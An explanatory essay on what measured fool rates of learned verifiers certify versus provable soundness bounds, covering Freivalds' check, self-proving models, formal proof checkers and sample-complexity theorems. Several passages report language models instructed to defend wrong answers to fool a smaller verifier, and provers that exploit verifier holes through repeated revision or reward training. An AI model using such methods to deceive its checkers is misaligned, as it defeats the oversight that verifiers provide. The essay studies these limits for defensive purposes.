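# Empirical Soundness of Learned Verifiers: What the Numbers Certify

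## What a soundness number measures

A learned verifier is a model trained to accept or reject another system's claims, proofs or solutions. Developers use learned verifiers to choose among candidate answers, to supply the reward signal when training a larger model, and to screen output that nobody has time to read. They want the verifier to reject every false claim. This property is usually called soundness, a term from complexity theory, where a verifier is sound if no party can make it accept a false claim except with small probability. Papers on learned verifiers mostly report a different quantity, the share of false claims that one or more particular attackers got the verifier to accept.

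Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) provide a simple case in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had one language model write solutions to grade-school math problems and trained a second, smaller model to predict whether each solution was correct. The first model is the prover, the untrusted party that supplies a claim (for example, that the answer to a word problem is 18) and an argument for it. The second is the verifier, the trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. "Trusted" means that the verifier runs as its designers built it, outside the prover's control, though it can still make mistakes. In this experiment, the verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a cutoff to turn that score into a verdict.

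Several kinds of trained model can serve as verifiers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which a verifier learns to judge correctly while a prover learns to make the verifier accept, whether or not the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues adapted this method. A reward model gives an output a numerical score, usually to train another model, and acts as a verifier once a cutoff is set. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to rule on a response, often against a reference answer. Step-by-step checkers, listed as process reward models in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, score each step of the reasoning separately. A debate judge also receives an opponent's response. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and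 Goyal, 2026), a weaker model decided whether a stronger model's answer was correct after a critic had agreed or disagreed with the answer.

### Completeness and soundness

The terms "completeness" and "soundness" go back to 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described proof as a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little. Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007) gives the standard definitions. Completeness requires that for every true claim, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that for every false claim, every prover makes the verifier accept with probability at most 1/3. This 1/3 is an upper limit on the soundness error, and designers can make the error much smaller. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable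 Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents as provers, using protocols with a proved soundness error of at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million.

Completeness requires that some prover can convince the verifier of correct solutions, while soundness requires that no prover can convince it of incorrect ones. Anil and colleagues describe these in machine learning terms as the "possibility of perfect recall" and the "guarantee of perfect precision". A training run can demonstrate completeness, at least on the test problems, by producing a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts. A run that ends without a successful deceiver shows only that one prover failed, and another might still succeed.

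Neither requirement is worth much alone. A verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero.

### The two quantities in symbols

Write V for the verifier, P for a prover and x for a claim. The soundness error of V is

s(V) = the maximum, over all false claims x and all provers P, of Pr(V accepts x from P).

The fool rate of an attacker A with budget b on n test problems, each carrying a false claim, is

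F(A, b, n) = (number of the n false claims that V accepts from A) / n.

The budget b covers whatever the attacker may use: samples, training steps, model size, access to the verifier, and hours of human work. F estimates the true fool rate f(A, b), the probability that A with budget b fools V on a false claim drawn from the same source as the test problems. Another draw of n problems would give a somewhat different value of F. The soundness error and the fool rate differ in the claims and provers they cover, the randomness they average over, and what determines which claims are false.

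Soundness error is defined by the worst case, the false claim that the verifier is most likely to accept. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, an algebra student whose language model scores 90 percent on algebra benchmarks and has just answered his question with 42. The 90 percent is an average over questions, so it gives him no guarantee about this answer. A verifier with a small soundness error would give him one, because the bound holds for each question separately. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), a set of lecture slides on the same work, calls these two kinds of trust average-case and worst-case.

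A fool rate also depends on the choice of test problems. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, used the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, with the language model Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier. Two versions of the prover, both instructed to defend wrong answers, fooled the verifier on 12 and 18 questions, or 6.1 and 9.1 percent. In ordinary runs with the same models and questions, the prover's first answer was wrong 47 times, and the verifier accepted it unchanged in 7 of those cases, or 14.9 percent. The verifier therefore accepted honest errors at a higher rate than deliberate deception. The sample of 47 is small, but the most likely explanation is that the rates cover different mixes of questions. Honest errors are concentrated on hard questions, where the smaller verifier is probably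 weak too, whereas the deceptive provers had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including the easy ones.

The classical definition of soundness covers all provers, including, as Amit and colleagues note, those with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the verifier works. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately use a narrower formal definition, which requires the verifier to withstand only provers from the same model family as the helpful one, since those are the models people will be asking for answers. This restriction is sensible for a closed product, but stops being sensible once a person or a newer model can submit solutions. Their experiments cover an even narrower range, a limited set of attacks, and they write that more comprehensive attacks come closer to measuring soundness. Zhang and colleagues also state clearly that their two fool rates cover two strategies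 and do not estimate the bound in their theorem, which holds against every prover that adapts to the conversation.

Even for a single attacker, the soundness figure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that uses test suites to decide whether a repair works. A patch known to be wrong passed the tests on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks when the attacker had one attempt, and on 28.5 percent when it could keep revising. The test suites are ordinary programs and were the same in both measurements.

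In the textbook definition of soundness, the probability comes from the verifier's own coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by drawing one requirement at random from the full list and checking it against fixed records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule violates exactly one, the check misses the violation with probability 0.99, however clever the prover is. That error probability is high, but it is a property of the checking procedure, and more random draws will lower it.

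A fool rate combines the verifier's randomness, if it has any, with the attacker's random choices and the random selection of test problems. The 9.1 percent above could come from a verifier that this prover fools every time on 18 questions and never on the other 180, in which case the soundness error is 1. It could equally come from a verifier that the prover fools about one time in eleven on any question. Zhang and colleagues ran each question once per condition, so the count cannot distinguish these cases.

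Finally, a soundness number depends on what counts as true. Theorists settle this by assumption. Amit and colleagues, for example, fix a function that gives the correct output for every input before introducing any prover. In the formal analyses of debate that Zhang and colleagues discuss, human judgments define what is correct, so a mistaken human judgment does not count as an error. Experimenters use an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues count a solution as correct when an algebra program matches its final answer to the known one, so a right answer with broken reasoning counts as a true claim. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer cares about the reasoning, accepting such a solution is a false positive.

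Answer keys also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi collect cases of this, including PRM800K, a dataset of judgments on reasoning steps in which about 20 percent of the labels are wrong. In another study, researchers used a model's supposedly wrong answers as examples of incorrect answers, but 16.4 percent of them were right. A flawless verifier tested on that set would accept the mislabeled answers and show a fool rate of 16.4 percent.

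### The inequality between them

The two quantities stand in a fixed relation as long as both use the same standard of truth. Take any attacker A, any budget b and any false claim x. Whatever A does, it is one of the provers over which the maximum in s(V) ranges, so the probability that V accepts x from A is at most s(V). Random choices by the attacker do not help it escape: Arora and Barak note that if a prover with random choices makes the verifier accept with some probability, then by averaging some prover without them does at least as well. This holds for every false claim, and an average of numbers that are each at most s(V) is itself at most s(V). Therefore

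f(A, b) ≤ s(V) for every attacker A and every budget b.

The soundness error s(V) is a probability for a single run of the verifier. If an attacker may submit k proofs of the same claim to a verifier that uses fresh randomness each time, and testers count a success when any of them passes, the upper bound on the success rate rises from s(V) to k times s(V). Testers who report the best of many submissions against a randomized verifier should say so, because the reported rate can exceed the soundness error without contradicting it.

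A fool rate is therefore a lower bound on the soundness error, so an attack can refute a soundness claim but cannot establish one. Suppose someone claims that Haiku 4.5, used as above, has a soundness error of at most 1 percent. The prover succeeded on 18 of 198 questions, which refutes the claim. Allowing for chance in the draw of questions, that prover's true fool rate is roughly between 6 and 14 percent, and the soundness error cannot be lower. If the prover had succeeded on none of the 198, the lower bound would be near zero, and the soundness error could still be anything from there up to 1.

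The maximum in the inequality includes provers that make honest mistakes as well as malicious ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the Haiku verifier accepted 134 of the Sonnet prover's 417 wrong first answers unchanged, or 32.1 percent. If the claims include exam questions of that difficulty, this false-acceptance rate is a higher floor than either deceptive prover supplied. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the same kind of exchange between two language models, accordingly makes no claim of formal soundness for a language-model verifier with fixed weights. It asks whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, which can be measured with averages.

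### One accepted proof in a million

A hypothetical verifier shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose each false claim has a million possible false proofs, and a deterministic verifier (one that always gives the same verdict on the same input) accepts exactly one of them. An attacker who submits 100 of the million, chosen at random, has a 100 in 1,000,000 chance of including the accepted one, and so succeeds on about one claim in 10,000. Testers who try this attack on 1,000 claims will see no successes about nine times out of ten, and will then report a fool rate of zero.

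The same attacker's fool rate is 1 percent with 10,000 tries and 50 percent with 500,000. With a million tries, the attacker can submit every possible proof and always succeeds. At a thousand submissions per second, that takes under 17 minutes per claim. An attacker's budget can also include access to the verifier's weights, which might let it find the accepted proof without searching. The verifier is the same in all these cases, and its soundness error is 1.

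For a fixed claim, the worst case of a deterministic verifier is either 0 or 1. If the verifier accepts some false proof, a prover that submits that proof always succeeds, and if it accepts none, every prover fails. The figures of one in 10,000, 1 percent and 50 percent describe how well an attacker searches. Many learned verifiers are deterministic, because a network with fixed weights and a fixed cutoff always returns the same verdict for the same solution. A judge that samples its reply at random can have a worst case between 0 and 1, as the conference organizer did.

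Real checkers have holes of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of math answer checkers, which are ordinary programs. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. A test set with only smaller reference answers would not reveal this flaw, but anyone who knows about it can exploit it on every problem with a reference answer that large.

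One intermediate number does describe a deterministic verifier: the share of false claims for which at least one acceptable false proof exists. In the invented example, that share is 100 percent. An attack gives only a lower bound on it, as with the soundness error. If the SWE-bench test suites are deterministic, the 28.5 percent is such a bound, because a wrong patch that passes exists for each of those tasks, and the attacker did not find one for the remaining 71.5 percent.

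## Proofs that hold against every prover

A bound on the soundness error covers provers that nobody has built yet, so experiments with existing provers cannot establish it. The bound comes from the verifier's random choices and the mathematical structure of the task, neither of which the prover controls. Freivalds' check, a test for matrix multiplication that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, uses both, and its bound can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

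### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a prover claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The verifier could multiply A by B itself, which takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Freivalds' check costs less:

1. The verifier tosses a fair coin for each of the n columns and writes the results as a vector t of zeros and ones.
2. It computes Bt, then A(Bt), and separately Ct.
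3. It accepts if A(Bt) equals Ct and rejects otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about n² multiplications, so with n = 1,000, one round takes about 3 million instead of a billion.

A true claim always passes. If the claim is false, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, in some row j and column k. The check passes only if every entry of Dt is zero, including entry j, which equals d·t_k plus a sum that does not involve t_k. Whatever the other coins showed, entry j changes by d when t_k changes from 0 to 1, so it can be zero for at most one value of t_k. Since t_k is a fair coin, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

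For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last entry is 51. If the coins give t = (1, 1), the verifier gets A(Bt) = (41, 93) and Ct = (41, 94), and rejects. If they give t = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the false claim passes. The claim passes whenever the second coin gives 0, which happens exactly half the time.

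Twenty rounds with fresh coin flips reduce the probability to 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For the matrices with 1,000 rows, the twenty rounds together take about 6 percent as much computation as a full multiplication.

This argument doesn't depend on the prover's skill or computing power, but it does require the prover to commit to C before the verifier tosses the coins. A prover that knew t in advance could put its error in a column where t is zero and pass every time. Shu and colleagues impose the same condition on the protocols in their benchmark, where the prover never receives the verifier's random seed.

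Random choices also constrain a prover that answers questions. Shu and colleagues give an example in which the prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and lines) are different, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks which graph it started from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If one is just a relabeling of the other, the shuffled copy contains no information about the verifier's choice, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time.

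### Repeating a check

The twenty factors of 1/2 multiply because the limit holds in every round, whatever happened in the rounds before. In general, if a false claim satisfies

Pr(round m passes, given everything before round m) ≤ q for every round m and every history,

then it passes n rounds with probability at most qⁿ. The rounds need not be independent. The prover may study the earlier rounds and adapt its answers to them, as long as the limit applies again each time. In Freivalds' check it does, because D stays fixed and the new coins have nothing to do with the old ones. *Trust but Verify* states the same formula for repeated rounds of conversation, but does not apply it to the language models it tests.

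If a learned verifier has a measured fool rate of 5 percent, running it five times and requiring it to accept every time does not guarantee a rate of 0.05⁵, about one in three million. That multiplication requires a 5 percent limit for each problem in each run, but the measured rate is an average over test problems. For example, a deterministic verifier that accepts the attacker's false proofs on 5 of 100 problems will accept the same 5 proofs on every run, so its fool rate stays at 5 percent.

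A verifier that samples its verdicts has a milder version of the problem. Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker's false proof for problem x passes one run. The measured fool rate estimates the average of p(x). The chance of passing n separate runs is the average of p(x)ⁿ, which is never smaller than the nth power of the average of p(x) and can be much larger. If p(x) is 1 on 4 of 100 problems and 0.01 on the other 96, the fool rate is about 5 percent for one run, and the chance of passing all of five runs is still 4 percent. An attacker who can choose the problem will choose one of the four on which the false proof always passes.

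Language models seem to fail in this concentrated way. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested several on variants of grade-school math problems and found that the failures were systematic, not random. By sampling from inputs where failures were likely, they needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than with uniform sampling. The models were solving problems rather than verifying solutions, but the same kinds of network serve as verifiers, and there is little reason to expect their errors to be more evenly spread in that role.

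### Checks that a person may get wrong

The verifier in the textbooks carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Anyone who applies their protocol has to supply two numbers for each round. The first, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. The second, c, is a lower limit on the probability that the person executes the check correctly. In the worst case every mistake lets the false claim through, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most

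r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. For a person who makes no mistakes in Freivalds' check, r = 1/2, so the score doubles with each pass. It reaches 16 after four passes and 32 after five, so the person accepts after the fifth.

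Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts any given false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does. If the claim is false and the score is M, the next check passes with probability at most r and then raises the score to M/r, so the expected score afterward is at most M. Since the score starts at 1, its expected value can never exceed 1, even if the person stops early. If the score had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, stopping at that point would give an expected score above 1, which is impossible. The person can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 1/δ and can choose each question based on the conversation so far, provided that r remains a valid limit after every possible history.

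A second theorem covers true claims. Let a be the lowest probability, in any round, that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If a and c are the same in every round and the score can reach the threshold within K rounds, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but a true claim can also fail the check.

Zhang and colleagues use these formulas to compare two ways of checking a product of 20 × 20 matrices (with arithmetic modulo 101). The person either multiplies the matrices in full and compares the result with the claimed product, or runs five rounds of Freivalds' check. Both methods get the same total effort, and both must accept a false claim at most 5 percent of the time and a true claim at least 90 percent of the time.

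| Review in Zhang and colleagues' example | Upper limit on accepting a false claim | Lower limit on accepting a true claim | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' check | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

A person who does the full multiplication correctly never accepts a wrong product, so the 6.2 percent reflects only the person's possible mistakes. Each of the five smaller checks is weaker, but their error limits are multiplied together, and the example assumes that each check is much easier for a person to do.

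The result depends heavily on that assumption. Zhang and colleagues chose the numbers for mental load, and when they halve the load of the full multiplication, its two limits become 3.4 and 96.6 percent and it meets both targets. The 6.2 percent is also calculated as if every slip led to a false acceptance, although a slip in multiplying matrices will more often produce a mismatch and a rejection. The table therefore compares what the two methods can guarantee under assumed human reliability, and gives little evidence of how often people would err.

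A valid bound can also be too weak to use. In the conference-schedule example, the organizer finds a single violation among 100 requirements only by drawing that requirement, which has a 1 percent chance on each draw. If the organizer executes each check correctly with probability 0.9, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks, and the chance of executing all of them correctly is practically zero. Freivalds' check does better because at least half of all possible coin vectors reveal a single wrong entry in a matrix product.

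The number c is the hardest to obtain. It must hold even against a prover that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the person checking them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over participants or tasks does not establish this. Replacing the person with a trained network raises the same difficulty, because the network's measured accuracy is also an average and the theorem requires a limit that holds after every history.

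### Provers with limited computing power

Freivalds' check withstands even a prover with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this statistical soundness, and they call a protocol that has it an interactive proof. Many protocols in practical use are what they call arguments, which offer only computational soundness. The verifier would accept certain false proofs, but no prover can find one in a feasible amount of time, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

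A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, for example 256 bits. In many protocols the prover first sends the fingerprint of its data, and later reveals the parts that the verifier asks for. The verifier relies on the prover being unable to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Such files must exist, since there are more files than fingerprints, and a prover with unlimited computing power would find one. The soundness error of such a protocol can therefore be close to 1 under the definition that covers all provers. The invented verifier that accepts one false proof in a million has the same weakness, but here the search is astronomically longer and cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts.

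"Efficient" in this theory usually means polynomial time: the prover's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A statement about growth says nothing about a particular key, though, and a bank has to choose a particular key. Concrete security fills this gap with two numbers. Write s_t(V) for the soundness error when the maximum covers only provers that spend at most t. A concrete security claim then has the form

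s_t(V) ≤ ε,

meaning that no attacker who spends at most t succeeds with probability above ε. This looks like a fool rate with a stated budget, but a fool rate describes one attacker with that budget, while the security claim covers all of them.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), for example, describes how a company can prove that a particular language model, whose weights it has publicly committed to, produced a given reply to a given prompt. The interactive version of the protocol has a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, in a model that treats the hash function as perfectly random. This figure includes a 30-bit "proof of work", which makes a cheating prover compute about a billion hashes for each attempt at one step. In the non-interactive version, hash outputs replace the verifier's coin tosses, so a cheater can keep trying until it gets favorable ones. By the usual estimate, a cheater who computes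 2⁶⁰ hashes succeeds with probability roughly 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰³ = 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

### When a hardness assumption changes

Cryptographers consider a problem hard because many capable people have failed to find a fast way to solve it. Someone may still find one, and two results from 2026 show different ways that can matter.

The first concerns lattices, regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption and signature standards rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, because quantum computers could break the older systems. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make them more efficient. Other systems use unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. In November 2026, Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice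 problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concludes that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. At their present sizes, the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The algorithm does mean that if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than experts had thought. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

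Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and recommends that users choose the highest security level their application can support.

In the second case, a new attack reduced the estimated work needed to break a scheme, but that work still grows exponentially. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which makes it a verifier, because it accepts or rejects the claim that the holder of a secret key signed a message. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a better way to attack it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimated that recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, now takes about 2³⁸ units of work instead of 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of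 67 million. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no production system was affected. But anyone who had relied on the 2⁶⁴ figure was now wrong about the security of HAWK-256, even though HAWK itself had not changed.

No new algorithm can invalidate the soundness bound of Freivalds' check. The bound requires only that the coins are fair, that the prover cannot predict them, and that the verifier does the arithmetic correctly.

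### Models that prove their own answers

Designers can use a provably sound verifier with a learned prover. Amit and colleagues call a model "self-proving" if it answers a question and then convinces a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is correct. Designers write the verifier by hand for one task, prove that its soundness error s holds for every input and every prover, and train only the prover.

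Amit and colleagues measure a model's performance as an average. Its "verifiability" β is the probability, over questions drawn from a stated source, that the verifier accepts the model's answer. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model answers at least a fraction β − s of the questions correctly. A user who cares about one particular answer can run the verifier on it.

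Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. To prove that y is the greatest common divisor of x₀ and x₁, the model supplies two whole numbers z₀ and z₁, which may be negative. The verifier accepts if y divides both x₀ and x₁ and if

y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁.

Paradise gives the example of 92 and 78, whose greatest common divisor is 2. The proof is the pair −11 and 13, since −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2, and 2 divides both numbers.

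No false answer can pass. Any number that divides both x₀ and x₁ also divides y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, so the greatest common divisor g divides y, and y is at least as large as g. But y is also a common divisor, so it cannot be larger than g. A claimed answer of 1 for the pair 92 and 78 would pass the division test, but no coefficients could produce it, because every sum of multiples of two even numbers is even. The soundness error is zero, and the verifier uses no randomness.

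Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with about 6 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. When trained only to give answers, the model was right 99.8 percent of the time but proved none of its answers. They then trained it on transcripts, each containing a question, the right answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. It was right 98.8 percent of the time but proved only 60.3 percent of its answers. When the transcripts also included intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor and the coefficients, the model proved 96.7 percent of its answers and was right 98.6 percent of the time.

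These percentages measure completeness. The first of these two models could not prove 38.5 percent of its answers, though they were correct. The verifier rejects these answers, so they pose no danger, but the user has to ask again or find a better model. The rates would change with other numbers or another test sample, but the soundness error would stay at zero, even for a model trained deliberately to cheat.

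A sound verifier also provides a safe training signal. In the second method that Amit and colleagues propose, the model generates its own proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts. This kind of training can reward a model for finding flaws in the verifier, but the divisor verifier has none, so the model can earn more reward only by proving more correct answers. As Paradise points out, developers have since adopted closely related training methods for large language models, but the verifiers they use have rarely been provably sound.

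Shu and colleagues apply the same division of labor to much larger models. In each of their benchmark's 100 cases, a language-model agent must convince a fixed verifier of a true claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 62 cases on average over three runs, and the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra in 41. On the 40 cases with several rounds of questions, Sol found the right method but still failed in 8, and Terra in 7, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the protocol. A low score means that the agent left true claims unproved. The benchmark omits false claims because the proved limit on the soundness error already covers them.

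In principle, the approach applies far beyond arithmetic. A 1990 theorem, which Paradise cites, implies that every yes-or-no question a computer can settle with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. The practical obstacle is that someone must first define the question precisely enough for a computer to settle it.

### What a formal proof checker certifies

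Mathematicians and programmers use formal proof checkers, and Lean is a widely used one. In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Shu and colleagues include Lean among their verifiers, together with Dafny, which checks claims about programs, and DRAT, a format for proving that a logical formula has no solution. If the rules are consistent and the checking program has no bugs, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get a false theorem accepted.

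The guarantee covers only the theorem as written in the formal language. Suppose a programmer wants to know that a program sorts lists, and formally states that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this claim, and the checker will rightly accept a proof of it. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Zhang and colleagues note that their own framework has the same limit, since checking a formal object does not show that the object faithfully represents the original claim in ordinary language.

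The Sable system has a gap of this kind, and Solberg measures it. The proof covers a version of the language model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because the original's floating-point results can vary with the hardware and software that run it. On one standard text collection, the two versions had the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at 86.3 percent of positions. The proof establishes that the whole-number version produced the reply, but not that the original model would have produced it or that the reply is true.

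A protocol's soundness proof may also fail to cover the software that implements it. Solberg describes a competing system from Anthropic, FlashProve, whose developers proved the protocol sound in Lean but only tested the programs that run it. A bug in those programs could let a false claim through even though the theorem is correct.

People can read a short formal statement and judge whether it expresses what they meant. When statements are long or number in the thousands, developers may want one language model to translate the informal claims into formal statements and another to approve the translations. The formal checker would remain sound for the statements it receives. But a false claim could still pass if the approving model accepted a wrong translation, so the whole system's soundness error would depend on that of the approving model, which is a learned verifier.

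## Theorems about trained verifiers

The soundness proof for Freivalds' check starts from the verifier's rule, which fits in three lines. The rule of a trained verifier consists of millions or billions of weights, and nobody can analyze them one by one. Theorems about trained verifiers therefore start from the training data, the set of rules that training could have produced, or the strength of the attackers that the verifier faced. Some of these guarantees cover every possible prover, but all of them depend on conditions that are hard to meet or, for a large network, hard to check.

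### Three goals for a verifier that learns

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) analyze verifiers that check a solution one step at a time. Given a problem and the steps so far, the verifier decides whether the latest step follows. It accepts the whole solution, which they call a reasoning trace, only if it accepts every step. A training algorithm uses examples to choose the verifier from a fixed set of N candidates. Balcan and colleagues assume that one of the candidates judges every step correctly, but the algorithm does not know which one.

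They set three goals:

1. Low average error: on traces from a fixed source, the verifier errs at most a fraction ε of the time.
2. Gold-standard checking: on all but a fraction ε of problems, the verifier accepts a few known correct traces and rejects every other trace.
3. No false acceptance: the verifier never accepts a faulty trace, and on most problems it accepts most of the correct ones.

### Low average error

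For this goal, the training examples are traces from the source, and an expert has marked each one as correct or identified its first faulty step. The verifier errs if it rejects a correct trace, accepts a faulty one, or misidentifies the first faulty step. The training algorithm picks any candidate verifier that makes no errors on the examples.

A short argument shows how many examples are enough. Call a candidate bad if its error rate on the source is above ε. A bad candidate handles one random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so the probability that it handles m independent traces correctly is at most

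(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

There are at most N bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most N·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ, the tolerated risk of an unlucky sample, when

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), an error limit of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives (13.863 + 2.996)/0.01, or about 1,686 traces. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69. Balcan and colleagues mention choosing among K language models as verifiers, and for 100 models the formula gives about 760 traces.

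The candidates for a neural network are all possible settings of its weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, for which the formula gives 1.1 trillion traces. A second version of the theorem replaces ln N with a quantity based on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. This version covers infinite sets of candidates, but the VC dimension is also very large for a large network.

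Without the assumption that one candidate is perfect, Balcan and colleagues can guarantee only that the chosen verifier's error rate is within ε of the best candidate's, and the number of traces needed for their guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the example with a million candidates, their proof shows that about 351,000 traces are enough.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies to the average error rate over correct and faulty traces together. If 5 percent of the source's traces are faulty, a verifier with a total error rate of 1 percent could accept one in five of the faulty ones.

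### When the prover tries again

Developers often let a prover revise its solution in response to the verifier. When the verifier rejects a step, the prover replaces that step and resubmits, repeating this until the verifier accepts a solution. Balcan and colleagues identify two reasons why a guarantee of low average error does not cover this use.

The prover's chance of getting a faulty trace accepted grows with the number of attempts. If the verifier accepts each new faulty trace with probability 1 percent, independently of the others, the prover succeeds within 300 attempts with probability 95 percent.

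The other is that the revised traces no longer come from the original source. Suppose a verifier accepts every trace containing a certain kind of faulty step, and such traces make up 0.5 percent of the source. The verifier meets the 1 percent target. But a prover that keeps revising may find this kind of step and then use it on every later problem. If it does, the verifier's error rate on the traces it now submits is 100 percent. The theorem doesn't limit the error rate on the new mix of traces that the verifier's feedback has produced.

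### Gold-standard checking

Under the second goal, only the problems come from a fixed source, and the traces can be anything a prover might write. The training algorithm then needs a trusted solver that supplies every acceptable trace for each training problem, and each problem must have only a few such traces. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a program for logic puzzles that always branches in the same way and so produces a single trace.

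The verifier can learn to reject every faulty trace from far fewer examples than there are faulty traces. Any trace outside the gold standard must depart from it at some step, so a verifier that rejects every possible first departure rejects all such traces, whatever steps follow. The algorithm takes each correct beginning of a gold-standard trace and adds every possible wrong next step as a negative example. With one gold-standard trace of 10 steps and 1,000 possible steps at each point, this gives 9,990 negative examples, which together rule out all but one of the 10³⁰ possible traces.

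The proof for low average error also works with problems in place of traces. A candidate that fails on more than a fraction ε of problems has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of failing on none of m training problems, so about 1,686 problems are again enough for a million candidates.

This guarantee is much closer to soundness. On at least 99 percent of problems, no prover can get a faulty trace accepted, however many attempts it makes and however well it knows the verifier. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on the share of problems where the verifier would accept a faulty trace, while attacks give only a lower limit. The soundness error can still be 1, because the verifier may accept a faulty trace on the remaining 1 percent of problems.

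The conditions are hard to meet outside formal puzzles. The verifier rejects correct solutions that the trusted solver did not produce, which rules out most open-ended mathematics. The algorithm also must list every possible next step. If a step is any sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps.

A verifier that meets this goal can also be used to solve the problems when the list of possible steps is short. If a problem has a single gold-standard trace, one can try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for the second step, and so on. In the example with 10 steps, this takes at most 10,000 questions. Balcan and colleagues conclude that learning to verify in this strict sense is then about as hard as learning to generate the solution.

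### Never accepting a faulty trace

Most problems have many correct solutions, and no solver can list them all. For the third goal, each training example is a problem with one trace picked at random from all its correct ones, so the training data contains no incorrect traces.

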